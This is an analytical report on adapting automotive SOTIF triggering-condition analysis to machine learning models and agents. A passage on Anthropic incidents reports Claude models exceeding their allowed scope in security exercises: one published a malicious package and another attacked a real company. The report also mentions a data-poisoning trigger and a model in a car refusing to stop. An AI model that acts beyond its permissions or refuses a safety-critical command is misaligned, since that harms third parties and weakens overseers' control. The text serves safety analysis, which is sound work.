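# Identifying the input conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour in machine learning systems

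## How car-safety engineers use triggering conditions

A triggering condition is a specific circumstance, such as low sun or a half-hidden road sign, in which a system behaves dangerously even though nothing in it is broken. The term comes from car engineering. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) uses it in ISO 21448, its standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Car-safety engineers keep lists of triggering conditions and use them to redesign systems, choose tests and decide what to monitor on the road. Machine learning systems also fail more often in some circumstances than in others, and researchers have developed their own methods for identifying those circumstances. It is less clear whether the engineers' practice would also work for these systems, from networks that recognise pedestrians to chatbots and software agents.

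### From a bend in the road to a collision

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) describes a car with an assistance function that keeps it in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The function relies on a radar whose field of view is too narrow for curved roads. This usually doesn't matter, but when the car enters a bend with a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane, the radar detects that vehicle late, and the car brakes late and hits it from behind. The crash happens even though no part has failed and the software has run as written.

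Engineers divide such an event into links, for which ISO 21448 has fixed names.

| Link | Meaning | In the radar example |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A specific condition of the situation that activates an insufficiency | A slower vehicle ahead in the lane, on a curve |
| Functional insufficiency | A shortcoming in specification or performance | A field of view too narrow for curves |
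| Output insufficiency | The inadequate output of one component | Late detection |
| Hazardous behaviour | Behaviour of the whole vehicle that can lead to harm | Late braking |
| Harm | Injury to people | Occupants hurt in a rear-end collision |

The triggering condition here is the combination of a bend and a slow vehicle. Neither a bend alone nor a slow vehicle on a stretch where the radar covers the lane is hazardous. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on modelling errors in AI-based driving systems, similarly says that when a perception system misses an object, the condition includes both the object and whatever else contributed to the miss, such as bad weather or the object's unusual appearance. Listing only "curve" would therefore be too coarse to test against.

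Engineers distinguish the triggering condition, which is part of the situation, from the insufficiency, which is part of the system. ISO illustrates this with an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard on a motorway. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the inaccurate perception. ISO has engineers call a suspected circumstance a "potential" triggering condition until they have established that it can set off the reaction.

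Harm usually requires more than one thing to go wrong. The function in the radar example is a Level 2 system on the industry's scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), so the driver must keep watching the road and can still brake. ISO works through a similar case in which the car also has a camera that checks whether the driver is attentive. For harm to occur, one triggering condition must send the car onto a wrong path, the driver must be inattentive, and a second triggering condition must stop the camera system from dealing with the inattention. The formal definition covers both conditions, so a circumstance that only disables a safeguard is also a triggering condition.

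### Why a fault-free system needs its own standard

Functional safety, the older branch of car safety, deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its standard, ISO 26262, now in its second edition (2018), covers both random hardware failures and systematic faults such as coding errors. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that engineers rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the people involved can still avert the harm). They use these ratings to assign an integrity level to the system.

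All of this assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as intended, and the radar car shows how that can be untrue. An engineer can find a fault by comparing the product with its specification. That comparison can miss an insufficiency, because the specification may be incomplete or the technology may have reached its limit. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes ISO 21448 as adding incomplete requirements and technical limitations to what the older standard covers. A cruise control has the first kind of insufficiency if its specification leaves a gap in the rules on following distance, and a sensor with a short range has the second.

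The distinction between functional insufficiencies and systematic faults is partly a convention. ISO concedes that one could treat an insufficiency as a systematic fault, since someone chose the wrong radar, for example, but it justifies the separate standard on the grounds that insufficiencies call for different measures. The distinction is still useful for machine learning, because a trained network that misses a pedestrian in fog may contain no error that a programmer could identify. In its introduction to the standard, ISO lists poor perception of the environment, lack of robustness to varied inputs and unexpected decisions as typical causes of hazardous behaviour in fault-free systems, and adds that they matter particularly for functions that use machine learning.

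### Four areas of scenarios

SOTIF work sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) gives the usual numbering. Area 1 contains known non-hazardous scenarios, Area 2 known hazardous ones, Area 3 unknown hazardous ones, and Area 4 unknown non-hazardous ones. SOTIF work aims to reduce the risk from Areas 2 and 3.

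The case of the slow vehicle on a bend starts in Area 3, because nobody has noticed the problem yet. It moves to Area 2 when analysis or a test drive reveals it, and to Area 1 if the engineers then fit a radar with a wider view and confirm that the car brakes in time. A list of triggering conditions can guide work on Area 2, because engineers can use each entry to choose a repair and a test. The list cannot include the conditions in Area 3, which nobody has found yet, so the standard requires separate evidence about what the list leaves out.

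### The work cycle of ISO 21448

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise the standard's nine working clauses (5 to 13). Engineers start from a specification and design (Clause 5) and identify hazardous behaviours the vehicle could show (Clause 6). They set a behaviour aside if every hazard it creates is either generally controllable or harmless. Unintended emergency braking remains in the analysis because a following driver cannot always avoid a collision, which can injure people. The analysis extends beyond the operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For example, the operating domain of Conrad and Schildbach's planned functions is German motorways without pedestrians, at −20 to +50 °C.

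Under Clause 7, engineers search systematically for insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that activate them, then judge whether the system's response is acceptable. The resulting list can be long and finely divided. For example, the database behind *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) narrows environmental conditions to weather, then snow, then heavy snow.

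If the response is not acceptable, the engineers improve a component, restrict the function, hand authority back to the driver or make a foreseeable misuse less likely (Clause 8). For the radar car, that might mean a wider field of view or a lower speed in bends. Any such change alters the specification, so the engineers have to restart the process and search the modified system for insufficiencies.

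Once no further change seems necessary, the engineers plan verification and validation (Clause 9). They test the known hazardous scenarios on individual components and on the whole vehicle (Clause 10). They look for unknown ones by exploring real traffic and running long fleet tests (Clause 11). They then review all the evidence and recommend for or against release (Clause 12). Monitoring continues in the field (Clause 13), partly to check whether the risk estimate made at release was right. ISO added this clause in 2022, when the full standard replaced a preliminary specification from 2019.

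The judgement about release turns on residual risk, the risk that remains after the safety measures are in place. To decide how much is tolerable, engineers set an acceptance criterion in advance. In an example from the standard's annex, which Betschinske and colleagues analyse, an emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. The benchmark is a distance:

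B = M / A

where M is the distance that all vehicles in a market cover in a year, A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year, and B is the average distance between collisions. If drivers covered 600 billion kilometres and had 300,000 such collisions, B would be 2 million kilometres, and the system could brake without cause at most once in that distance. Engineers can tighten the figure with a safety factor. They can also correct it for collisions in which the driver in front had braked for good reason.

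This benchmark is strict because many false brakings cause no collision, but lenient because it ignores the rear-end collisions that the system fails to prevent. It also doesn't specify how to test a system, so engineers translate it into a validation target, such as a number of kilometres to drive and a maximum number of false brakings allowed over that distance. Betschinske and colleagues note that for more highly automated cars, this method gives test distances that are too long to be feasible. They reviewed the proposed ways of shortening the tests and found gaps in all of them, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

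### What the standard covers and leaves out

ISO 21448 applies to functions that need awareness of the surroundings to be safe and get it from complex sensors and processing algorithms. These include emergency intervention systems and driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5, in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. The standard explicitly covers functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, as well as remote operation of a vehicle where it can create a safety hazard. It excludes functions with long-trusted methods of design and testing, such as airbags.

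Reasonably foreseeable misuse is in scope, and ISO divides it into direct and indirect misuse. Direct misuse can cause hazardous behaviour, so it is a potential triggering condition. For example, a driver might switch on a motorway function in a city, where the car then fails to react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse, such as falling asleep while a Level 2 system is steering, makes hazardous behaviour harder to control but cannot cause it, so it is not a triggering condition.

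Cybersecurity threats are out of scope and are covered by a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The scope also excludes what ISO calls feature abuse, "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", and hazards that come directly from a technology, such as eye damage from a laser sensor. Because the distinction is based on intent, a careless user can be part of a triggering condition but an attacker cannot. Excluding attackers leaves little out of a catalogue of weather and road layouts, but it leaves out much more from a catalogue for a public chatbot.

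### Later standards for AI components

ISO 21448 (2022) treats machine learning mainly in an annex. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024) goes much further. It adapts two older standards to AI components, building on ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. It adds a causal model of where an AI system's insufficiencies come from, a life cycle for AI safety work, and guidance on deriving safety requirements, managing datasets and arguing that the result is safe. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not. For example, an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance falls outside ISO 21448 because it needs no awareness of traffic.

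ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the analysis of vehicle-level hazards to the older standards. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it assumes that somebody has already divided the tolerable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but this has not been done for Level 3 systems (where the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over). A project that China launched in September 2026, under joint Chinese and US leadership, is meant to address this gap. In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), the researcher Li Bo gives a ceiling of one failure per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would have to divide among AI subsystems and scenarios. At an average of 50 kilometres an hour, that is one failure in 500,000 kilometres, though it is not stated how severe a failure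 must be to count.

ISO is also revising its own documents. It began studying a working draft of the second edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* on 3 July 2026, according to the project record. The revision is at an early stage, and the scope statement still has the 2022 wording, which excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse. ISO/PAS 8800 is becoming a series of standards, for which ISO registered a part on vocabulary in October 2026. ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, a committee draft, would extend the approach beyond road vehicles to machines such as excavators.

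### Some machine learning terms

To build a machine learning model, developers choose a general structure, today usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values. They then run a procedure that adjusts those values until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, called the training data, so they do not write out the rules for turning an input into an output. Developers measure the model's error rate on test data, which they have kept out of training. Because this rate is an average, it can be low even when the model fails often in some rare circumstance.

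Patel and colleagues describe two typical weaknesses. A model may react unpredictably to events unlike those in its training data (a lack of generalisation), or it may treat two nearly identical inputs differently (a lack of robustness). Lack of generalisation becomes a pressing problem under distribution shift, when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in training and testing. For a perception network trained on summer roads, the first snow causes such a shift. A shift can also be gradual, as new kinds of vehicle appear on the streets.

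Several methods for finding triggering conditions use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually computed by a neural network, that represents an input. Similar inputs have similar embeddings, so photographs of foggy roads may form a group even if nobody labelled them "fog". Software can then check whether a model's errors are concentrated in that group.

A language model is a network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Its input is the prompt and the conversation so far. A general-purpose model has no operating domain as narrow as a motorway without pedestrians. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search the web, edit files or run programs over many steps. Each step's result becomes part of the next step's input, so the circumstances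 in which an agent misbehaves may arise partway through a task and result partly from its own earlier actions.

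## What a triggering condition is for a learned model

An early perception system for self-driving cars had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman attributes this to training data that apparently included neither rain nor construction zones, where people often wear yellow.

The triggering condition in this case is a person in bright yellow in the car's path. A photograph in which the system missed one person is only a failing input. The failure mode, or the form the failure takes, is missing someone who is there. The hazard, or potential source of harm, is a car that keeps moving towards a person it has not detected. The functional insufficiency is in the network, which has not learned that a bright yellow shape can be a person.

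A triggering condition describes the situations in which a system fails, such as "pedestrians in yellow". A tester can photograph these situations, count them and add them to the training data. People often record a failure mode by mistake, such as "misses pedestrians", which describes the system's output and so gives a tester no idea which situations to test. The same failure mode can have several triggering conditions, such as fog or a parked van that hides half of the person.

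In ordinary software, one failed test shows a defect, but Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that this isn't true of neural networks. Mistaking one picture of a panda for a gibbon does not show that a network is defective, and users may be satisfied if such mistakes happen once in 10,000 cases. To derive a triggering condition from a failing input, someone has to work out what that input shares with others on which the model fails.

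### Defining the condition

ISO 21448 defines a triggering condition by its contribution to hazardous behaviour. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that the standard never defines hazardous behaviour. The standard's diagrams show hazardous behaviour arising when triggering conditions activate functional insufficiencies, which makes the definitions circular.

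Putze and colleagues avoid the circularity by defining a hazard only in terms of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. The standard's definitions of triggering conditions and insufficiencies can then be used unchanged. Behaviour includes omissions. In their example, an automated car is behind a truck with plates of ice on it and cannot fully observe the truck's load. The hazardous behaviour is the car's failure to adjust its distance.

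Developers of a learned model have to decide what counts as hazardous behaviour before they look for the conditions that trigger it. The car safety standards count only injury to people as harm, which is too narrow for a chatbot. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a language model whose text is biased in ways that harm some groups more than others. She also warns developers not to assume a system is safe because it does what they intended, since the intention itself can lead to harm.

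Once developers have settled what counts as hazardous behaviour (H), the definition can be adapted to learned models. A triggering condition is a property C of the situation that meets three requirements:

- Someone can tell whether C is present without looking at the model's output.
- C can occur in the operating domain.
- Bringing C about makes H more likely.

The first requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that the model gets wrong", which would otherwise count as a perfect triggering condition despite being useless. The second ties the list to the system's actual use. The third refers to probability because a learned model rarely fails every time a condition is present. It takes judgement to decide how large the increase must be before a condition is listed.

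### Exposure, rate, lift and share

Four quantities describe how much a condition matters:

- Exposure, P(C), is the proportion of inputs in use that have the condition.
- The rate, P(H|C), is the proportion of those inputs that lead to hazardous behaviour.
- Lift is P(H|C) / P(H|not C), the rate with the condition divided by the rate without it.
- The share is P(C) × P(H|C) / P(H), the proportion of all hazardous events that occur with the condition present.

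Suppose a model behaves hazardously on 0.1% of all inputs. A certain condition is present in 2% of inputs, and the model behaves hazardously on 3% of those. Out of 100,000 inputs, 2,000 would have the condition, and the model would behave hazardously on 60 of them. It would also behave hazardously on 40 of the 98,000 inputs without the condition.

| | Inputs | Hazardous events | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
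| Condition present | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| Condition absent | 98,000 | 40 | 0.041% |
| All inputs | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

The condition accounts for 60% of the events, and the lift is about 74. If a repair lowered the rate with the condition to the rate without it, the overall rate would fall from 0.1% to about 0.04%.

A condition can have a high lift and still account for few events. If the same condition were present in only 0.01% of inputs, its lift would still be about 74, but it would account for less than 1% of the events. The share of events is therefore a better guide to which repair to make first, at least among events of similar severity. The rate is more useful for deciding whether the system should operate at all when the condition is present.

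The share also depends on the mix of inputs. Wiesbrock describes a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while another reverses the numbers and measures 86%. At Germany's ratio of about three dogs to four cats, the accuracy is 90.7%. With "the picture shows a dog" as the condition, the lift is 3 in all three cases, because the error rates are always 15% for dogs and 5% for cats. But dogs account for 25% of the errors in the first test, 96% in the second and 69% at the German ratio. A team that ranked its repairs by either test set could easily get the order wrong.

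Car engineers use some of these words differently. As Putze and colleagues explain, ISO 21448 calls the probability of meeting a triggering condition its "occurrence", and uses "exposure" for being in a situation where the hazard could lead to harm. The two can be related, and ISO 21448 requires engineers to allow for this, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). For example, if low sun is most common when children walk to school, multiplying the average frequency of low sun by that of children crossing will understate the risk.

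### Signs of failure and causes of failure

Testers estimate P(H|C) by observing inputs in which the condition happened to be present. This can differ from P(H|do(C)), the rate they would find if they imposed the condition themselves.

Suppose that 10% of a pedestrian detector's inputs show rain, and that it fails on 2% of rainy inputs and 0.1% of dry ones. Umbrellas appear in half of the rainy inputs and 1% of the dry ones, but have no effect on the detector. The detector will fail on about 1.7% of inputs with an umbrella and 0.2% of those without, a lift of 8.5. But if testers edited an umbrella into every picture, the overall failure rate would stay at 0.29%.

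A list meant to guide repairs needs the rate under imposed conditions. A team that saw the lift of 8.5 might collect thousands of umbrella pictures for retraining and leave the problem with rain unfixed. The observed rate is enough for some other purposes. For example, a car that slowed down whenever it detected umbrellas would slow down mostly in the rain, when its detector is weak.

A team can also overlook a real cause. If low sun impairs a camera but mostly occurs on empty roads where little can go wrong, the observed lift may be close to 1. A property with a high observed lift is best treated as ISO's "potential" triggering condition until someone has imposed it and measured the effect.

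### When single errors are harmless

A car's detector processes many images every second, and missing a vehicle in one of them usually does no harm because the car can brake slightly harder a moment later. Krzysztof Czarnecki and Hiroshi Kuwajima address this in *STEAM & MoSAFE* with STEAM, a refinement of the ISO model that ties triggering conditions to sequences of errors. A "hazardous error pattern" specifies how large the errors must be and how they must be distributed over time to cause hazardous behaviour.

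Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and braking gently for a stationary vehicle. Without errors, it stops after 15 seconds, five metres short of the vehicle. They divide this time into 150 steps and calculate what happens if the braking is interrupted. If fewer than 19 steps are interrupted, the car can avoid a collision by braking harder. The timing also matters. In their example, two interruptions totalling four seconds lead to an impact at 6 metres per second, but so does a single badly timed one of 2.39 seconds.

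An average error rate can hide this difference. Suppose a detector misses the vehicle in 5% of time steps, and each miss interrupts the braking for one step. If the misses are independent, 19 or more will occur in only about one approach in 5,000. If the detector misses the vehicle only in fog, but does so throughout the 5% of approaches that take place in fog, the car will crash in one approach in 20 unless someone intervenes. A test that scores images one by one will give the same result in both cases. The rate P(H|C) should therefore refer to whole approaches, or to whole tasks for a software agent.

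STEAM also separates the circumstances that affect the system's input from those that determine whether its behaviour does harm.

| | Affects the camera's input | Does not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Affects whether a failure to brake does harm | An obstacle in the lane | Road friction |
| Does not affect it | The obstacle's colour | Circumstances that engineers can ignore |

A triggering condition must affect the input, since otherwise it could not set off an error. Slippery roads make a missed obstacle more dangerous, but they don't cause the camera system to miss it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate the probability of a hazardous scenario as

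P(HB, S) = P(HB|S) × P(S)

where HB is the hazardous behaviour and S is the set of circumstances in which it leads to harm. An entry in a catalogue therefore needs to record both what sets off the errors and the circumstances in which they are dangerous.

### Hard cases

Some triggering conditions are combinations of ordinary objects. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. In the first case, a self-driving car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and drive on. In the second, it must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, and perhaps none of them raises the failure rate by itself.

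The definition covers this case as long as C can be a combination of properties, but the number of combinations makes testing difficult. A description with 100 yes-or-no properties has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and most of them will be too rare to test by waiting for them to occur.

A perturbation that no person can name is a harder case. In the best-known version of the panda example, researchers added a faint, calculated pattern to the picture. People still saw a panda, but the network classified it as a gibbon. Adding the pattern clearly causes the error, and a program could check for it without looking at the network's output, so it counts as a triggering condition if it can occur in the operating domain. However, an engineer could describe it in a catalogue only by naming the procedure that produced it. Being nameable is therefore an additional requirement, which matters more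 when people have to read the list than when software uses it to monitor inputs.

An attacker can also plant a trigger in the training data. Suppose someone adds pictures of stop signs with a small sticker on them, labelled as speed limit signs. The trained network may handle ordinary stop signs well but misread almost any with the sticker. This condition is easy to name once found, and its rate and lift are very high. But its exposure is close to zero until the attacker starts putting stickers on signs, so the share calculated from past use can't be used to estimate future risk. ISO 21448 leaves deliberate tampering to the cybersecurity standard. It still makes sense to list the trigger for a learned model, because the test and much of the repair would be the same if the sticker had got into the data by accident.

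Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer nine times and a dangerous one the tenth. Even a single input therefore has a rate of hazardous behaviour. P(H|C) is the average of these rates over the inputs that have the condition, and testers have to run each input several times to estimate it.

A single run can make a model look safer or more hazardous than it usually is. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. In one of them, an internal research model recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten further actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns, so the good outcome in the original run may have been luck.

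### Models that were told they were in a simulation

The Anthropic incidents also test whether a triggering condition can be identified at all. The models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's.

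One possible triggering condition is that the models mistook real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic tested this by editing the records of the incidents and rerunning the models from chosen points. When Mythos 5 was rerun from just before it committed to publishing the package, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the proportion of reruns in which its written reasoning noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns with or without this evidence. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

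Opus 4.7 had already noted in its reasoning that the company was real. What changed its behaviour was information about whether it had permission.

| What Anthropic added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

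For Opus 4.7, "a real target within reach and no clear statement that it is off limits" describes the triggering condition better than "a target that looks simulated". Anthropic cautions that its edits cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment, and that the earlier steps of an attack may partly influence the results of reruns that start in the middle of it.

The momentum from a model's own recent actions is part of the triggering condition. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. One definition quoted in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) requires a triggering condition to be external to the vehicle. For an agent, that would exclude the record of its own recent actions, which was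 one of the things that affected Mythos 5. The adapted definition includes that record because it refers to the whole situation.

The real internet connection made the attacks harmful, since the same actions in a sealed simulation would have hurt nobody. Under STEAM's distinction, it therefore belongs in the catalogue as a circumstance of harm. The connection could influence the models only through clues in their input, such as security certificates. Those clues and the missing prohibition are parts of the triggering condition. The configuration error was a fault in the ordinary sense, but it was in the test environment, and it exposed a weakness in models that had no broken part.

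How often such conditions arise in normal use is unknown. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour in these runs, so the figures do not estimate rates for ordinary users. Anthropic admits that, before the incidents, it had never tested a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope.

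### The argument for adapting SOTIF

The definition can be made to fit learned models, but this does not show that a catalogue of triggering conditions would be worth keeping. The argument for keeping one depends on six premises, each of which can be disputed.

1. Engineers can describe the operating domain. A general-purpose model may not have one.
2. Hazardous behaviour follows conditions that people can name. Some errors follow patterns that nobody can put into words, and others may be scattered too thinly to form a pattern.
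3. A listed condition holds beyond the cases that revealed it. Any handful of failures has many features in common, so the one that an analyst picks out may be a coincidence or may disappear when the developer updates the model.
4. Engineers can put a limit on the risk from unlisted conditions. Koopman argues that rare events are so numerous that their combined risk is significant even though each one is very unlikely.
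5. No attacker chooses the inputs. People deliberately look for prompts that make public chatbots misbehave, and once they find one, its past frequency is no guide to how often it will occur.
6. Repairing listed conditions lowers the risk. Koopman warns that retraining sometimes fails, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

The first premise comes before the others, because without an operating domain there is no population of inputs from which to calculate exposure.

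### Describing an operating domain

Engineers already have a standard format for describing driving conditions. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) specifies a hierarchy of static and dynamic operating conditions from which they can build a description. It is mainly for cars that drive themselves within limits (Levels 3 and 4).

Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs shows that engineers need to know how common each condition is, as well as which conditions the domain permits. Specifying the probability of every combination would be unmanageable, so Wiesbrock asks experts how often each condition occurs overall and has them describe dependencies as functions (for example, how temperature varies with the season). Algorithms then fill in the remaining probabilities, and testers can draw representative test cases from the result. He demonstrates the method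 on automatic train operation. The method depends on the accuracy of the experts' estimates, which is likely to be lowest for rare conditions.

Experts usually write the description of a system's operating conditions early in development. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), this works when they understand the system and its surroundings well, but becomes harder as real-world systems grow more complex. The paper proposes deriving the description from data. It can then capture dependencies that experts would not think to write down, and developers can update it as new data arrive.

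A domain boundary drawn from training data inherits the gaps in that data. Koopman imagines a training set with one cluster of dry days and another of wet days. A road that is still damp after rain lies between the two, and a system might treat it as dry or wet. Software that draws the boundary has to put the damp road inside or outside the domain without any examples of one, whereas an expert would at least know that damp roads exist.

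Systems without machine learning face these difficulties too. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that any system operating in the open world needs a careful description of its possible inputs, whether or not it uses AI. In their view, AI also raises the question of whether the training and test data cover those inputs. If they are right, describing the domain is as much a problem for hand-written driving software as for a neural network, and car engineers have been able to work with imperfect descriptions.

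A description of a system's domain is also of little use if the system can leave that domain unnoticed. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that human operators have traditionally enforced the limits of a domain, as when a pilot avoids extreme weather. Without a human operator, the system itself has to stay inside its domain and respond safely if something forces it out. In the Anthropic incidents, "no internet access" was part of the stated domain, but nothing enforced it.

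### Operating domains for general-purpose models

The ISO standard on operating domains treats the domain as unlimited for cars that can drive anywhere (Level 5). A general-purpose language model is in a similar position, except that its tasks vary as well as its surroundings. Khlaaf argues that the lack of a defined domain has made the risks of such models intractable to evaluate, because there are too many possible applications. She proposes defining a domain for each application and assessing the risks within it. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* also applies the driving concept to other systems, in this case those that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk.

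Defining the operating domain seems feasible for a specific product, such as an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. The definition could cover who uses the agent, in which languages and for which requests, which tools it can operate, how much money it can pay out, and how long a conversation can last. The shop could use its own records to estimate how often each condition occurs. "The order belongs to a different customer" would then be a condition that testers could count and deliberately create, much like snow on a motorway.

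A product with a narrow purpose can still contain a general-purpose model. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "upstream" problems, which arise in the general-purpose model, from "downstream" ones, which arise in a particular use. The company that builds the product has little influence over the upstream problems, because another company chose the data and trained the model.

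Feakins and colleagues tested four language models in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken commands into code for controlling the car. The test used only 30 commands, ten each for highways, intersections and parking. Even so, one model refused an instruction to stop. Some responses took less than 0.1 seconds, but several of the models that do better on other tasks took many seconds, which is too slow for steering. Feakins and colleagues present these results as evidence that such failures exist, and do not estimate how often the failures would occur in everyday driving.

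The refusal also shows why hazardous behaviour has to be defined for each use. Developers train models to refuse some requests for safety, and an unnecessary refusal is usually just annoying in a chat window but can cause a crash in a moving car. The developer of the general-purpose model could not have classified this behaviour correctly without knowing where the model would be used.

The first premise therefore holds for many products built on general-purpose models, but not for the models as released. A developer can still impose a condition on a general-purpose model and measure how the model's behaviour changes, but can't work out what share of hazardous events the condition will cause until it knows who is using the model and for what.

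## Catalogues built by expert analysis

Engineers can start a catalogue before the system has failed by examining a description of the system and its surroundings for possible mismatches between the two. ISO 21448 calls for a systematic search of this kind but lets engineers choose the method. *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (Wan, 2025) states that no mature method exists. The main candidates are guide words, analysis of the commands that pass through the system, and ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of things and their properties.

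### Guide words

Engineers developed hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) for chemical plants in the early 1970s. A team from several disciplines takes each element of a design, picks a parameter, and combines it with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". In an example from *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), the element is a valve, the parameter is flow and the guide words are "too much". The team then asks what could make the valve let too much through and what would happen next.

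The same procedure can suggest conditions for a camera that detects pedestrians. If the parameter is the light reaching the lens, "no" could mean an unlit road, "more" low sun, and "as well as" reflections from wet asphalt. Researchers have adapted HAZOP to computer vision. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) describes the result as an extensive catalogue of known critical situations, which developers can use to judge how thorough their test data are.

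HAZOP's results depend heavily on who takes part. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), which adapts the method to systems with learned components, notes that choosing the parameters takes expert knowledge. A team would have found the problem with pedestrians in yellow only if somebody had thought of clothing colour as a parameter. Adding more parameters and guide words only partly helps, because the number of deviations soon becomes unmanageable, as *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) points out.

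### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks at how a system is controlled. It rests on the idea that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component, according to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026). This makes it a natural choice for fault-free systems. The method has four steps, which *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies to products that contain machine learning:

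1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands to each part and what feedback comes back.
3. They ask whether each command could create a hazard if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or short. Each case that could is an "unsafe control action".
4. They work out why each unsafe control action might occur and write the explanations down as "loss scenarios".

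Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, added a fifth step, deriving triggering conditions from the loss scenarios. They analysed one hazard of a driverless car, coming too close to a pedestrian. The car could do this by failing to stop for someone in its lane, or by leaving its lane towards someone nearby. From these two behaviours they derived 14 unsafe control actions, and set aside two that involved human error in remote operation. The other 12 produced 103 loss scenarios. They excluded almost half of these because their causes, such as failed control units, belong to functional safety, which left 55.

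In one case, the car reacts too late to a person in front of it. The analysts traced this to wrong information from the perception system and looked for something in the surroundings that could cause it. They recorded low sun as the triggering condition and the sensors' weak resistance to glare as the insufficiency. They linked the 55 scenarios to 18 conditions. Some conditions could explain more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible conditions.

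The middle steps are systematic, but the first and last depend on what the analysts already know. In the first step, the analysts have to identify the hazards themselves. If the team had forgotten that a car can swerve towards a pedestrian, the list would have left out any condition that only causes swerving, and no later step would have revealed the gap. In the last step, the control structure shows that the perception system could pass on wrong information, but someone still has to know that low sun dazzles sensors. The total of 18 also depends on how much detail the team chose to include, because it merged several kinds of weather that ISO 21448 lists separately.

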